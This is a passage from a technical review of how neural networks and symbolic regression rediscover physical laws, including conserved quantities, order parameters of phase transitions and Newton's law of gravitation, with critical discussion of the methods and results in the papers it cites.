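One can train a network to compute a conserved quantity by making it give the same output at every point on a trajectory. The method must also rule out trivial answers, as Eureqa's search had to. Schmidt and Lipson did this with ratios of derivatives, and neural methods use several other safeguards.

*Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) treats finding conserved quantities as a classification problem. A siamese network applies the same function f to two states and uses the squared difference of the results to predict whether both states belong to the same trajectory. The training data were 50,000 matching pairs and 50,000 shuffled pairs. A constant f can't distinguish matching pairs from shuffled ones, so the network needs a quantity that differs between trajectories.

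For a body orbiting a fixed centre, the network classified about 97 percent of new pairs correctly, and f was close to

$$-403\,(x v_y - y v_x),$$

which is the angular momentum times a constant. It had no correlation with the energy, presumably because one conserved quantity was enough for the task. To find the energy, Wetzel and colleagues simulated new orbits that all had the same angular momentum. This works only for someone who has already identified the first quantity and can control it.

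The paper also applied the same method to special relativity, where the network had to recognise when two moving observers had recorded the same event. The network found the spacetime interval, $-t^2+x^2+y^2+z^2$. With the interval held fixed, its accuracy fell to 57 percent, which suggests there is no second invariant to find. The paper cautions that a network too weak to find one would also fail.

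Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, replaced the pairs with a "noise-variance" loss. Their network, ConservNet, minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big[\operatorname{Var}_j\big(f(x_{ij})\big) + \big|\,Q - \operatorname{Var}_j\big(f(x_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij})\big)\big|\Big],$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th state on trajectory $i$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The first term makes the output constant along each trajectory. The second requires it to vary by a set amount Q once noise has pushed the states off the trajectory, which a constant can't do. Without the second term, the network did collapse to a nearly constant output.

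A siamese network needs at least two trajectories to compare, but ConservNet can work with one. Ha and Jeong trained it on 6.5 seconds of measurements from a real double pendulum. Its output remained constant for the next 1.6 seconds, though they checked its agreement with the energy only by comparing plots of two-dimensional slices. On simulated orbits, ConservNet, like the siamese network, found angular momentum first, and energy only when all the orbits had the same angular momentum. Ha and Jeong suggest that scale is part of the reason, since the energy varied about ten times less than the angular momentum in their data and their loss may favour functions that change steeply. They also found the siamese method unstable. With the same settings, it classified 99.75 percent of the test pairs correctly in one trial and 50.03 percent in the next.

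Arora and colleagues learn the conserved quantity $I$ together with the equations of motion, which they write as $dx/dt = A(x)\,\nabla I(x)$, where $A$ is an antisymmetric matrix. Because $A$ is antisymmetric, $I$ stays constant along every trajectory. If $I$ had the same value at every state, its gradient would be zero and the model would predict no motion, which contradicts the data.

### Neural deflation

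Even with these safeguards, a second network can learn the square of the quantity the first one found. Zhu, Zhang and Kevrekidis (2023), in *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation*, designed a loss that prevents this. Their method requires the equations of motion, $dx/dt = u(x)$. A function $I$ stays constant if its gradient is perpendicular to the motion, so the loss for the first network is the squared cosine of the angle between $u$ and $\nabla I$. Because the cosine depends only on direction, the network can't reduce the loss by flattening its output towards a constant.

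For each later network, they divide the loss by a measure of how much of its gradient is perpendicular to the gradients of all the earlier ones. If the new network learns only a function $g(E)$ of a quantity $E$ that an earlier network found, its gradient is $g'(E)\,\nabla E$, which is parallel to $\nabla E$, so the perpendicular part is zero and the loss becomes infinite. They add networks until the loss jumps, and take the number trained before the jump as the number of independent conserved quantities.

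This count can be lower than AI Poincaré's because Zhu and colleagues also require the quantities to commute, a condition from Hamiltonian mechanics. The number of independent, commuting quantities is at most half the number of state variables, so the count for the planet in a plane is at most two, not three. A system that reaches this maximum is called integrable, and its motion is regular instead of chaotic.

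Zhu and colleagues report six commuting conserved quantities for three bodies in a plane, the maximum for 12 state variables, and call the system "fully integrable". But the three-body problem is the classic example of a non-integrable system. Only four of its conserved quantities commute: the energy, the two components of total momentum, and the angular momentum about the centre of mass. The sampling may explain the result. They drew every coordinate and momentum at random between −1,000 and 1,000. Unless the bodies are very heavy, they hardly attract one another at such distances, so the two momentum components of each body stay almost constant, which would give six conserved quantities.

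A later study found the same kind of error in another system. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation*, Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to learn the Hamiltonian from trajectories, then applied deflation to the result. One of their tests used the Calogero–Moser system, an integrable system in which particles on a line repel each other strongly at short range. With six particles, the method returned the correct count of six conserved quantities, but the learned Hamiltonian had almost no potential energy. The particles had moved at constant speed except during brief collisions, so the network had learned a Hamiltonian for particles that don't interact. Such particles also have six conserved quantities, one momentum each, which is why the count was correct even though the physics was wrong. Chen and colleagues noticed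 the error only because they looked at the learned Hamiltonian.

Neural deflation can also miss laws. The Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chain, a row of masses joined by nonlinear springs, conserves energy and total momentum, but both versions of the method found only one conserved quantity. This result contradicts the 2025 review *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves*, which states that the method consistently recovers complete sets of commuting laws.

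### From values to formulas

Any function of a conserved energy is also conserved, but symbolic regression needs a definite target. Liu and Tegmark therefore required the formula to equal 1 on one chosen trajectory and 2 on another. With this restriction, AI Feynman recovered 10 of 13 formulas. It failed on the direction of the long axis of the planet's orbit, the energy of the three-body system, and the energy of the double pendulum at large angles. Eureqa had found the last of these from laboratory data.

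Wetzel and colleagues fitted polynomials to the output of their siamese network. This was enough for angular momentum, which is a polynomial in positions and velocities, but it failed for energy even though the output was strongly correlated with it. They then added 1/r as an extra input, where r is the distance from the centre, and the fit returned

$$\tfrac12 v_x^2 + \tfrac12 v_y^2 - \tfrac1r$$

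up to constants. The network had found the energy numerically without help beyond the fixed angular momentum. The formula needed more, since 1/r is the gravitational potential itself, and someone who didn't know the law would have had to guess which term was missing.

Ray (2026) provides similar help more systematically in *From Data to Laws*. Ray's program chooses its building blocks separately for each system, including logarithms for a predator–prey model whose conserved quantity contains them. It found a law in all four systems that Ray lists as having one.

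Ray's more useful contribution is a set of five systems listed as having no conservation law. The program reports none for any of them, matching the labels. Few tests of this kind include such controls, although a method that always reports a law would pass without them. One label may be wrong, because the five include the benchmark's double pendulum, which conserves energy unless it has friction.

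### Laws that hold only nearby

Even a quantity that is constant throughout the training data may not be a law of the system. Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026) base this warning on the flow-box theorem in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*. Near any state in which the system is moving, one can choose coordinates in which the trajectories are parallel lines. If the system has d state variables, one coordinate runs along the lines and the other d − 1 stay constant on each line. The system therefore has d − 1 independent conserved quantities in a small enough region, whatever its physics.

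Their simplest example is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y.$$

Both coordinates grow at the same rate, so y/x stays constant and every trajectory runs straight out from the origin. But no nonconstant continuous function is conserved on the whole plane. These lines all meet at the origin, so a continuous function that is constant on each line must have the same value on all of them.

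Adriazola and colleagues trained deflation networks on square regions centred on (2, 0). The networks found a conserved quantity when the region stopped just short of the origin, but when it included the origin, the loss rose sharply there. On the double pendulum, their method found two conserved quantities at low energies, but the second gradually failed as they included higher energies.

The breakdown isn't always visible. The Hénon–Heiles system, a standard model of chaos with four state variables, has a second conserved quantity only for one special setting. At settings close to it, Adriazola and colleagues found that a false second conserved quantity kept a low loss throughout the range they tested, and more data from the same range might not have exposed it.

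### Training on constancy alone

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a Yale course project, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate predictions conserve energy and whether a network can find the energy using only the fact that it stays constant. They simulated three systems: a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring.

For the first question, they trained a diffusion model, which generates each change of state by removing noise from a random starting guess. They also nudged its predictions towards constant energy, as estimated by another network. The predicted trajectories were close to the true ones, but the energy fluctuated far more in the predictions.

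| System | Mean squared error | Energy fluctuation, simulation | Energy fluctuation, predictions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios make the failure look worse than it is. The true energy is constant, so the fluctuations in the simulation are only numerical error. A more precise simulation would have made the ratios larger without changing the predictions. A fluctuation of 0.023 is less than 0.2 percent of the range of the pendulum's possible starting energies, which is about 14 units. But the simulated runs cover only about half a period of the pendulum, and such errors can build up over longer runs.

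Bukowski and colleagues trained a network f to keep its output constant from one state to the next, with a penalty if the output varied too little between trajectories. They then computed the squared correlation (R²) between f and the true energy, which was 0.711 for the projectile, 0.00056 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. When they added a term that rewarded agreement with the true energy at the start of each trajectory, R² rose to at least 0.996 on all three.

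They conclude that many quantities stay constant and that the network needs a hint to select the energy. This explains the projectile well, because its horizontal velocity and the energy of its vertical motion both stay constant, and the network could have learned either or a mixture.

It is less convincing for the pendulum and the spring. Each has two state variables and so only one independent conserved quantity, which means any f that is exactly constant must be a function of the energy. Such a function can have an R² near zero if it falls and then rises as the energy increases, like the squared distance from the average energy. The loss allows this, but it would be odd for training to produce it for both systems.

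The loss may be a better explanation, because it compares states only 0.005 time units apart. Suppose the network for the spring returned the position x, which is not conserved. With the experiment's spring constant of 10 and an amplitude A, the mean squared change between neighbouring states is about 0.000125 A². The variance of x over the whole run, which ConservNet's loss would use, is about 0.3 A², or 2,400 times as large. A function of the energy would have zero loss, but the difference is too small to steer training strongly towards one. Position is also uncorrelated with energy if the mass starts equally often on either side, which would be consistent with the tiny R².

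Another of their results suggests that training can stop at a quantity that isn't conserved. They trained a simpler model, built from polynomials and trigonometric functions, on the pendulum. After a short run it returned mostly the kinetic energy, with an R² of 0.78, even though it received the energy hint. With twice as many passes through 50 times as much data, the R² rose to 0.9998.

Plotting the unaided network's output along whole trajectories would help show whether it is a function of the energy, which would stay constant, or the position, which would oscillate. Bukowski and colleagues don't report this, and they trained each network only once.

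Their energy hint is also stronger than the word "weak" suggests. The term has a small weight in the loss, but it gives the network a rescaled value of the true energy for every training trajectory, up to half a million of them for the pendulum and the spring. A network could probably learn the energy from that many labelled examples without any reward for constancy. They didn't train one on the labels alone, so the score of 0.996 is weak evidence that rewarding constancy helped.

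## Finding order parameters of phase transitions

Researchers have also tested neural networks on phases of matter, such as the magnetic and non-magnetic states of iron. Physicists already know both the temperature at which the phase changes and the order parameter, a measurable quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in another, so they can check a network against either. Networks often identify the right temperature while relying on some quantity other than the order parameter.

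The standard test case is the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. Each site of a square lattice holds a spin $\sigma$, which is either +1 or −1, and the energy is

$$E = -J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and $J$ is the strength of their coupling. Neighbours that agree lower the energy. The order parameter is the magnetisation, the average spin $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i$. At low temperatures most spins agree and $m$ is close to +1 or −1, while at high temperatures they cancel out. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives the transition temperature for an infinite lattice:

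$$T_c = \frac{2}{\ln(1+\sqrt2)} \approx 2.269,$$

in units of the coupling.

### A classifier with labelled snapshots

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, simulated snapshots of the spins at many temperatures and labelled each as above or below the transition temperature $T_c$. They then trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to predict the label. It classified 94 percent of new snapshots correctly on a lattice of 10 by 10 spins, and up to 99 percent on a lattice of 40 by 40. The network has one output for "low temperature" and one for "high temperature". As the temperature rises, the average low-temperature output falls and the average high-temperature output grows. The temperature at which they cross is the estimate of $T_c$.

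On the square lattice this estimate proves little, because the training labels were assigned using $T_c$. Carrasquilla and Melko therefore tested the same trained network on snapshots from a triangular lattice, where the transition temperature is $4/\ln 3 \approx 3.641$. The network's outputs crossed at 3.636.

To explain how the network might do this, they built a small one by hand. Up to a common factor, its three hidden neurons receive

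$$m-\varepsilon, \qquad -m-\varepsilon, \qquad m+\varepsilon,$$

and each fires if its input is positive. The output layer combines them so that the answer is "low temperature" whenever the magnetisation exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$ in either direction. This toy network put the triangular transition at 3.634. Since Carrasquilla and Melko chose its weights themselves, it shows that magnetisation is enough for the task, not that the larger network uses it. Better evidence comes from another three-neuron network, which they trained from random weights. After training, the inputs to its neurons were approximately linear functions of $m$.

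The triangular test is also easier than the close agreement suggests. On an infinite square lattice, the magnetisation below $T_c$ is $(1-\sinh^{-4}(2J/T))^{1/8}$, which is still about 0.78 at 3 percent below the transition temperature. Any threshold up to 0.78 therefore puts the transition within 3 percent of the right value. The magnetisation drops similarly steeply on the triangular lattice, so a rough threshold works there too.

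### Methods without the right labels

The labels also revealed that there were exactly two phases to find. *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning* (Wang, 2016) used no labels. Wang took 1,400 snapshots at temperatures from 1.6 to 2.9 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the spins that vary most across the data. One sum dominated, and it gave every spin the same weight, so it was the magnetisation. Its values clustered around zero for the hot snapshots and on either side of zero for the cold ones.

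The lattice's symmetry explains much of this success. Its edges wrap around, so all sites are equivalent and the correlation between two spins depends only on their relative position. The principal components of any data with this symmetry are waves across the lattice, and the data only determine which wave varies most. In a ferromagnet, spins correlate positively at every distance, so the wave that varies most is the one with infinite wavelength, which weights all spins equally.

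In a second, more demanding test, Wang kept the numbers of up and down spins equal, so the magnetisation was always zero. At low temperatures, the spins then separate into an up region and a down region. The analysis returned four components, sine and cosine waves along the two directions of the lattice. In plots of these components, the low-temperature snapshots surrounded the high-temperature ones, so Wang added the squares of the four components. The sum is a structure factor, which measures how strongly the spins vary at a given wavelength, and it falls as the regions dissolve. Wang reports not having known beforehand which quantity would mark this transition, which makes the test closer to a discovery than most. However, the transition temperature was already known, structure factors are standard in physics, and Wang, rather than the analysis, combined the components.

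A method also needs to avoid detecting a phase transition where none exists. *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Hu, Singh and Scalettar, 2017) applied principal component analysis to standard spin models and a less familiar one. Both this analysis and conventional simulation indicated that the less familiar model has no phase transition.

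Van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber (2016), in *Learning phase transitions by confusion*, instead guessed a transition temperature, labelled each snapshot as above or below it, trained a network on those labels, and repeated this for many guesses. Suppose the snapshots are spread evenly from temperature 1 to 3 and the phase changes at 2. A guess of 1.5 splits the cold snapshots into two equal groups that look alike but have different labels. The network can get only half of the cold snapshots right, so its overall accuracy is 75 percent. Accuracy is 100 percent at the correct guess of 2, and also at guesses of 1 and 3, because every snapshot then has the same label. A plot of accuracy against the guessed temperature is therefore W-shaped, and its middle peak marks the transition.

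For the Ising model, the middle peak was at $T_c$ on a lattice of 20 by 20 spins and slightly off on a smaller one. For a disordered chain of quantum spins, the method agreed with earlier work on how much disorder keeps the chain from reaching thermal equilibrium. On random data, the middle peak disappeared, as expected.

The method doesn't need an order parameter, but it assumes that the range contains a single transition. Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues say that they stopped training when a clear W had formed. This may be a source of leakage, because it uses the expected shape of the answer to decide when to stop.

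### Energy instead of magnetisation

Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, restricted a classifier's field of view to find out which quantity it uses. Their network computes a number from each small patch of the lattice, averages these numbers, and classifies the snapshot from the average. If it still classifies accurately with tiny patches, they contain all the information it needs. The network was trained only on snapshots from well below and well above the transition, so the labels didn't specify the exact transition point.

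| Patch size | Error on new snapshots (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| 28 × 28 (whole lattice) | 0.023 |
| 1 × 2 | 0.00000012 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.19 |
| Random guessing | 0.69 |

With patches of a single spin, the network can average only some function $f(\sigma)$. Because $\sigma$ is either +1 or −1, every such function has the form $a + b\sigma$, so the average depends only on the magnetisation $m$. In plots, the classification followed the magnitude of $m$. But the design had ruled out every other quantity, so this shows only that magnetisation distinguishes the phases fairly well.

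With patches of two neighbours, the general function is

$$f(\sigma,\sigma') = a + b\sigma + c\sigma' + d\,\sigma\sigma'.$$

The network could now use the magnetisation, the average product of neighbours, or a mixture. Its output was perfectly correlated with the average product, which is the energy per site up to a factor, and not with the magnetisation. So the network learned the energy, with a far smaller error. Energy is not an order parameter, because it is non-zero in both phases.

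The 2025 paper *Grokking vs. Learning* illustrates why energy works better. It notes that a classifier that ignores energy can mistake an ordered snapshot for a disordered one if the magnetisation happens to be low. For example, a cold lattice may split into one large up region and one large down region. The magnetisation is then zero, but the energy is low because few neighbours disagree.

Another, more general reason is that once a snapshot's energy is known, nothing else in the snapshot helps to determine the temperature. The probability of a snapshot at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, so at any given temperature, two snapshots with the same energy are equally likely. *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum* (Issa and Scalettar, 2026) uses this fact to explain what the confusion method measures. The best possible classifier for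 the method's labels needs only the energy, because those labels depend only on temperature. The same is true for Carrasquilla and Melko's labels.

Issa and Scalettar show that the middle peak of the W closely follows the maximum of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of snapshots changes as the temperature changes. For evenly spaced temperatures it is

$$F_T = \frac{C}{T^2},$$

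where $C$ is the heat capacity. A trained network came within 0.005 of the best possible accuracy and peaked at the same temperature. The confusion method therefore finds the Ising transition much as a measurement of heat capacity would.

The estimated transition temperature therefore depends on how the researcher spaces the data. The peak follows $C$ if the data are spaced evenly in $\ln T$, and $CT^2$ if they are spaced evenly in $1/T$. On an Ising lattice 32 spins wide, one estimate can be up to twice as far from the true transition as another, though the difference disappears as the lattice grows.

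Some definitions of success would not distinguish energy from magnetisation. *Deep learning of phase transitions with minimal examples* (2025) mentions that researchers sometimes treat a classifier's average output as an "effective order parameter". But any accurate classifier gives an output near one in one phase and near zero in the other, whichever quantity it relies on. *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) describes a search for formulas that are positive inside a chosen region and negative outside it, and relates this to the definition of an order parameter. For the Ising model, a constant minus the energy would satisfy this condition. Physicists usually also want the order parameter to reflect the symmetry that the ordered phase breaks. In the Ising model, that symmetry is flipping every spin, which reverses the magnetisation but leaves the energy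 unchanged.

### Phases without an ordinary magnetisation

Wetzel and Scherzer's method produced a more impressive result in SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. Each link of a four-dimensional lattice carries a 2 × 2 matrix, described by four numbers $a, b, c, d$. The order parameter is the Polyakov loop, the trace of the product of the matrices along a line that wraps around the time direction. The lattice was two steps long in that direction, so each loop contained two matrices.

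The classifier still worked when each patch contained one position in space and both time steps, but not when it contained a single site. Wetzel and Scherzer then trained a network on individual patches and fitted a general quadratic formula with 561 terms to its output. Four terms had coefficients between 7.2 and 7.5 in size, and the next largest were below 0.3. After rounding, the formula was

$$a_0a_1 - b_0b_1 - c_0c_1 - d_0d_1,$$

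which is half the Polyakov loop. The small patches couldn't contain the energy, whose terms involve neighbouring positions in space. But the output of the network that saw the whole lattice was also strongly correlated with the Polyakov loop, so the patch shape alone doesn't explain the result.

The short time direction made the formula much easier to find. With four time steps, the Polyakov loop would be a fourth-degree polynomial in 64 numbers, which in general has 814,385 terms. Principal component analysis had also indicated a transition in roughly the right place, but its components were not correlated with the loop.

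The XY model is harder. Its spins are arrows that can point in any direction in a plane, and on an infinite two-dimensional lattice their magnetisation is zero at every temperature above zero. The transition, at a temperature of about 0.89, instead involves vortices, points around which the arrows make a full turn. Vortices that turn in opposite directions stay paired below the transition and separate above it. A finite lattice does have a magnetisation, which shrinks very slowly as the lattice grows. At the transition it is proportional to $L^{-1/8}$, where $L$ is the lattice's width, so the lattice must be 256 times as wide to halve the magnetisation.

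Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, found that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the lattice, classified the XY phases well from the raw spin directions. However, its estimate of the transition temperature didn't shift with lattice size in the way theory predicts. In the confusion test on a lattice 64 spins wide, it learned every false boundary below the transition with more than 98.5 percent accuracy. They infer that the network used the magnetisation.

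Energy could explain the confusion result just as well, and neither explanation requires the network to use vortices. At low temperatures, the energy per spin rises by about half as much as the temperature. Around a temperature of 0.5 on this lattice, the energies at neighbouring temperatures in the data differ by about four standard deviations, so a threshold on energy could also reproduce almost any boundary.

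Beach and colleagues designed a network whose layers could compute the vortices exactly. When training started from the correct weights, the network still computed vortices afterwards on lattices at least 32 spins wide. When it started from random weights, the network never learned to compute them at any lattice size. Supplying the vortices as input improved the estimates from labelled data, but the confusion peak was then near a temperature of 1.0 instead of at the transition, 0.89. Issa and Scalettar's result suggests a reason, since the heat capacity of the XY model also peaks above the transition.

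In Ising gauge theory, the spins sit on the links of a square lattice. In the lowest-energy states, the four spins around each square multiply to +1. These states have topological order, which involves closed loops across the whole lattice, and no local order parameter identifies it. Carrasquilla and Melko trained a convolutional network to distinguish these states from infinite-temperature states, and it classified all of them correctly.

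They then tested what the network relied on by altering the snapshots. Flipping regularly spaced spins preserved the topological order but broke the rule for individual squares, and the network classified most of these states as hot. Joining pieces cut from different snapshots disrupted the loops but preserved the rule almost everywhere, and the network still classified the results as lowest-energy states. The network had therefore learned the local rule rather than the topological order. These tests are stronger evidence than a correlation because each alteration changed one of the two properties while largely preserving the other.

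Kernel methods have done better on hidden spin order. For example, if spins all lie along a vertical line, half pointing up and half down, their average is zero, but the average of the squared vertical component is not. More complicated orders appear only in products of more components. In *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning*, Greitemann, Liu and Pollet (2018) gave all products of a chosen number of spin components to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. They could read the order parameter from its coefficients after training.

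For an order with the symmetry of a tetrahedron, products of one or two components gave only noise, and products of three gave the correct order parameter. The most complicated case needed products of six. Its exact formula contains the golden ratio, 1.61803, and the method recovered 1.61784. The method worked even when the labels put the boundary as much as 40 percent away from the true transition temperature. But Greitemann and colleagues generated the data from a model in which they chose the hidden order, and they designed the classifier for orders of this type, so the test shows that the method can identify which member of a known family is present.

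### Laboratory data and new phases

*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) used data from quantum simulators, which are arrays of atoms controlled with lasers to behave like a chosen spin model. In one experiment, 64 atoms started in nearly the same state and later formed a checkerboard pattern. Calculations put the transition to the checkerboard at about 3.2 microseconds for a slightly smaller array and about 2.6 microseconds for a slightly larger one. Five established methods, including learning by confusion and principal component analysis, all indicated a change at about 1.1 microseconds instead.

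Cybiński and colleagues labelled the snapshots according to this earlier time and trained TetrisCNN, a network whose output they could convert into a formula. It classified 99 percent of the snapshots correctly using only a threshold on the average spin. The five methods had detected the atoms leaving their shared starting state, which is a gradual change and not a phase transition. A researcher who saw only that the methods agreed and that the network was 99 percent accurate could easily have concluded that they had found the phase transition.

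In a second experiment, on a quantum version of the XY model, the formula contained the square of the magnetisation in one direction, which is closely related to the accepted order parameter. It also contained two correlations between nearby spins in another direction, which are not order parameters. A network trained only on measurements in the first direction reached 70 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for one trained only on the second. Cybiński and colleagues therefore warn that the formula describes whatever helps classify snapshots, which may be an order parameter, another physical effect or an experimental error.

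Other input features can't always stand in for the order parameter. *Machine learning in phase transition analysis of lattice quantum gravity* (2025) compares 14 methods on three transitions in a model of spacetime. For one transition, the only input feature that gave correct results was the one that matches the conventional order parameter.

According to Cybiński and colleagues, machine learning has uncovered few unexpected phases. They name two notable examples, one from 2020 that used autoencoders (networks that compress data and reconstruct it) and one from 2021 that used support vector machines. Greitemann, Liu and Pollet worked on the second. Cybiński and colleagues think such discoveries are rare partly because researchers seldom apply machine learning directly to data from quantum simulators.

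Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate the search for phases in *Autonomous phase discovery*. Their program trains an autoencoder on states from one region of a model's parameters, then changes the parameters to move the compressed state as far as possible from those already seen. On a quantum spin chain with up to 200 known phases, it found up to 25 more phases than random sampling with the same number of simulations. In a model with 50 parameters, it reached phases that the simple constructions considered in the paper don't produce. The program needs no labels or target phase, but the compressed representation that guides it is not an order parameter, so a physicist still has to work out what distinguishes the phases it finds.

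## Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network

The phase classifiers could rely on any quantity that separated the phases, so researchers had to work out afterwards which one each classifier had used. Lemos and colleagues reduced this problem by using a graph network, whose edge function acts as a force law. They trained it on thirty years of solar system motion, then used symbolic regression to fit a formula to the edge function and recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

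### Messages that behave like forces

The approach goes back to Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*. They trained graph networks on simulated systems, mostly of six bodies with known masses. The edge function computes a "message" for each pair of bodies, and a second network turns the sum of the messages a body receives into a change in its velocity. They limited each message to as many numbers as space has dimensions, but nothing required it to be a force.

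They give a rough argument that this limit is enough. Suppose the second network, $g$, predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. If two neighbours contribute messages $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their forces per unit mass are $f_1$ and $f_2$, then

$$g(e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2 = g(e_1) + g(e_2).$$

This makes $g$ linear, so each message is the true force after some fixed stretching or rotation. The trained networks behaved this way. For a force proportional to $1/r$ in a plane, Eureqa described the first number in the message as

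$$\frac{0.46\,m_2\,\Delta y - 1.55\,m_2\,\Delta x}{r^2},$$

which is a mixture of the force's two components. Cranmer and colleagues also trained networks on inverse-square forces, but the formula they print is for $1/r$.

Wetzel and colleagues describe a 2020 follow-up that encouraged sparse messages and also produced a new formula for simulated dark matter.

### Thirty years of orbits

The masses of real planets aren't given in advance, so Lemos and colleagues had to learn them along with the force. Their data cover the sun, the planets and every moon heavier than $10^{18}$ kilograms, 31 bodies in all. They took positions and velocities from NASA's HORIZONS service at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained the network on the first thirty years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for validation.

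The data come from HORIZONS, which computes positions from models of the solar system's motion that astronomers have fitted to observations. Those models already include gravity, so the paper's description of the data as real observations needs some qualification. The computed positions agree very closely with measured ones, so the data do describe the real solar system. But they have no gaps and very little noise, and their accelerations come largely from Newton's law, so in this respect the test resembles one on simulated data.

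### What the design supplied

The network predicts the acceleration of body $i$ as

$$a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j} F(v_i, v_j, \mathbf{r}_{ij}),$$

where $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ is the displacement from body $i$ to body $j$. Each $v_i$ is a single adjustable number that stays the same throughout the data. Training adjusts these numbers together with the weights of $F$, a network with three layers of 128 neurons. It covers all 465 pairs of bodies, because Lemos and colleagues didn't assume that they knew which ones interact.

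The design contains several assumptions about mechanics:

| Assumption | How it enters |
|---|---|
| No place is special | The network receives displacements, not positions |
| No direction is special | Each training step rotates the data at random |
| Newton's second law | The model divides the total force by $v_i$ |
| Newton's third law | The model computes one force per pair and reverses its sign for the other body |
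| Forces act in pairs and add up | The model sums the outputs of $F$ |

If no direction is special and the displacement is the only vector available, the force must point along the line between the two bodies. These assumptions leave open only its strength, which is some function $\varphi(v_i, v_j, r)$ of the two masses and the distance between them. By the third law, swapping the masses leaves $\varphi$ unchanged.

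Now suppose the data show that a body's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, as is true of gravity. Then $\varphi$ divided by $v_i$ can't contain $v_i$, so

$$\varphi = v_i\,h(v_j, r)$$

for some function $h$. Swapping the masses must give the same force, so $v_i\,h(v_j, r) = v_j\,h(v_i, r)$. Dividing both sides by $v_i v_j$ shows that $h(v, r)/v$ is the same for every mass and depends only on $r$. If we call it $k(r)$, the force is

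$$\varphi = v_i\,v_j\,k(r).$$

The product of the masses in Newton's formula therefore follows from the built-in laws and one fact about the data. The network still had to learn that fact, the values of the masses, and the function $k(r)$. For gravity, $k(r) = G/r^2$, and the design did not supply the exponent.

Some technical choices did make it easier to learn. The network receives the logarithms of the masses and the distance, and it returns the force's strength on a logarithmic scale. On these scales Newton's law is

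$$\log\varphi = \log G + \log v_i + \log v_j - 2\log r,$$

which is a linear function, about the simplest thing a network can learn. The same is true of any other power law, so the logarithms favour power laws in general rather than the inverse square. Lemos and colleagues say openly that these units and the use of spherical coordinates helped.

### From the network to a formula

On the validation data, the predicted accelerations were typically off by about 4 percent. This corresponds to a squared relative error, the measure used, of about 0.2 percent. When Lemos and colleagues used the network to compute whole orbits, the orbits matched the data at first but diverged from it after several months.

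They then ran PySR on 500 new examples of the edge function's inputs and outputs. PySR searched for a formula for each component of the force separately, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its inputs were the learned masses, the three components of the displacement and the distance $r$. Supplying $r$ mattered because computing it from the components takes a square root, which PySR was not allowed to use. BACON's developers gave it more help of the same kind when they supplied the sines.

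PySR scores a formula by how much it reduces the error compared with the next simpler one, relative to the added complexity. Of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the highest score was

$$\vec F = -\,\frac{G\,M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

which is the inverse-square law, since one of the three factors of $r$ only cancels the length of $\vec r$. Each component contains seven quantities and six operations, for a complexity of 13. Lemos and colleagues mention a formula with a complexity of 17 whose predictions overlapped perfectly with those of the one with 13, so accuracy alone could not have decided between them.

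They also computed the three years of validation orbits with each leading candidate, and Newton's formula had the lowest error. It was also more accurate than the network PySR had extracted it from. They attribute this to the search's bias toward simple formulas, which removed the small errors in the network's version of the force.

### Masses and the gravitational constant

Orbits can't determine the masses and $G$ separately. Each acceleration is a sum of terms $G m_j/r^2$, so halving every mass and doubling $G$ leaves the motion unchanged. Lemos and colleagues therefore set the sun's mass to 1 and measured the other masses relative to it.

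An earlier workshop version of the study, *Rediscovering Newton's Gravity and Solar System Properties Using Deep Learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2021), reports a learned $G$ of $2.88\times10^{-4}$, about 3 percent below the true $2.96\times10^{-4}$. The units are cubic astronomical units per solar mass per day squared, where one astronomical unit is the earth's distance from the sun. In these units $G$ only expresses how strongly the sun pulls, and Kepler's third law gives the same number from the length of the year, as $4\pi^2/365.25^2$. Separating $G$ from the masses takes a laboratory experiment like Henry Cavendish's in 1798.

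The estimates of individual bodies' masses vary much more in quality. The table shows some values from the workshop paper, as base-ten logarithms of the mass relative to the sun's.

| Body | True value | Learned value | Learned mass ÷ true mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | −3.02 | −3.03 | 0.98 |
| Earth | −5.52 | −5.50 | 1.05 |
| Miranda (moon of Uranus) | −10.49 | −10.51 | 0.95 |
| Earth's moon | −7.43 | −8.29 | 0.14 |
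| Mars | −6.49 | −8.99 | 0.003 |
| Venus | −5.61 | −9.60 | 0.0001 |
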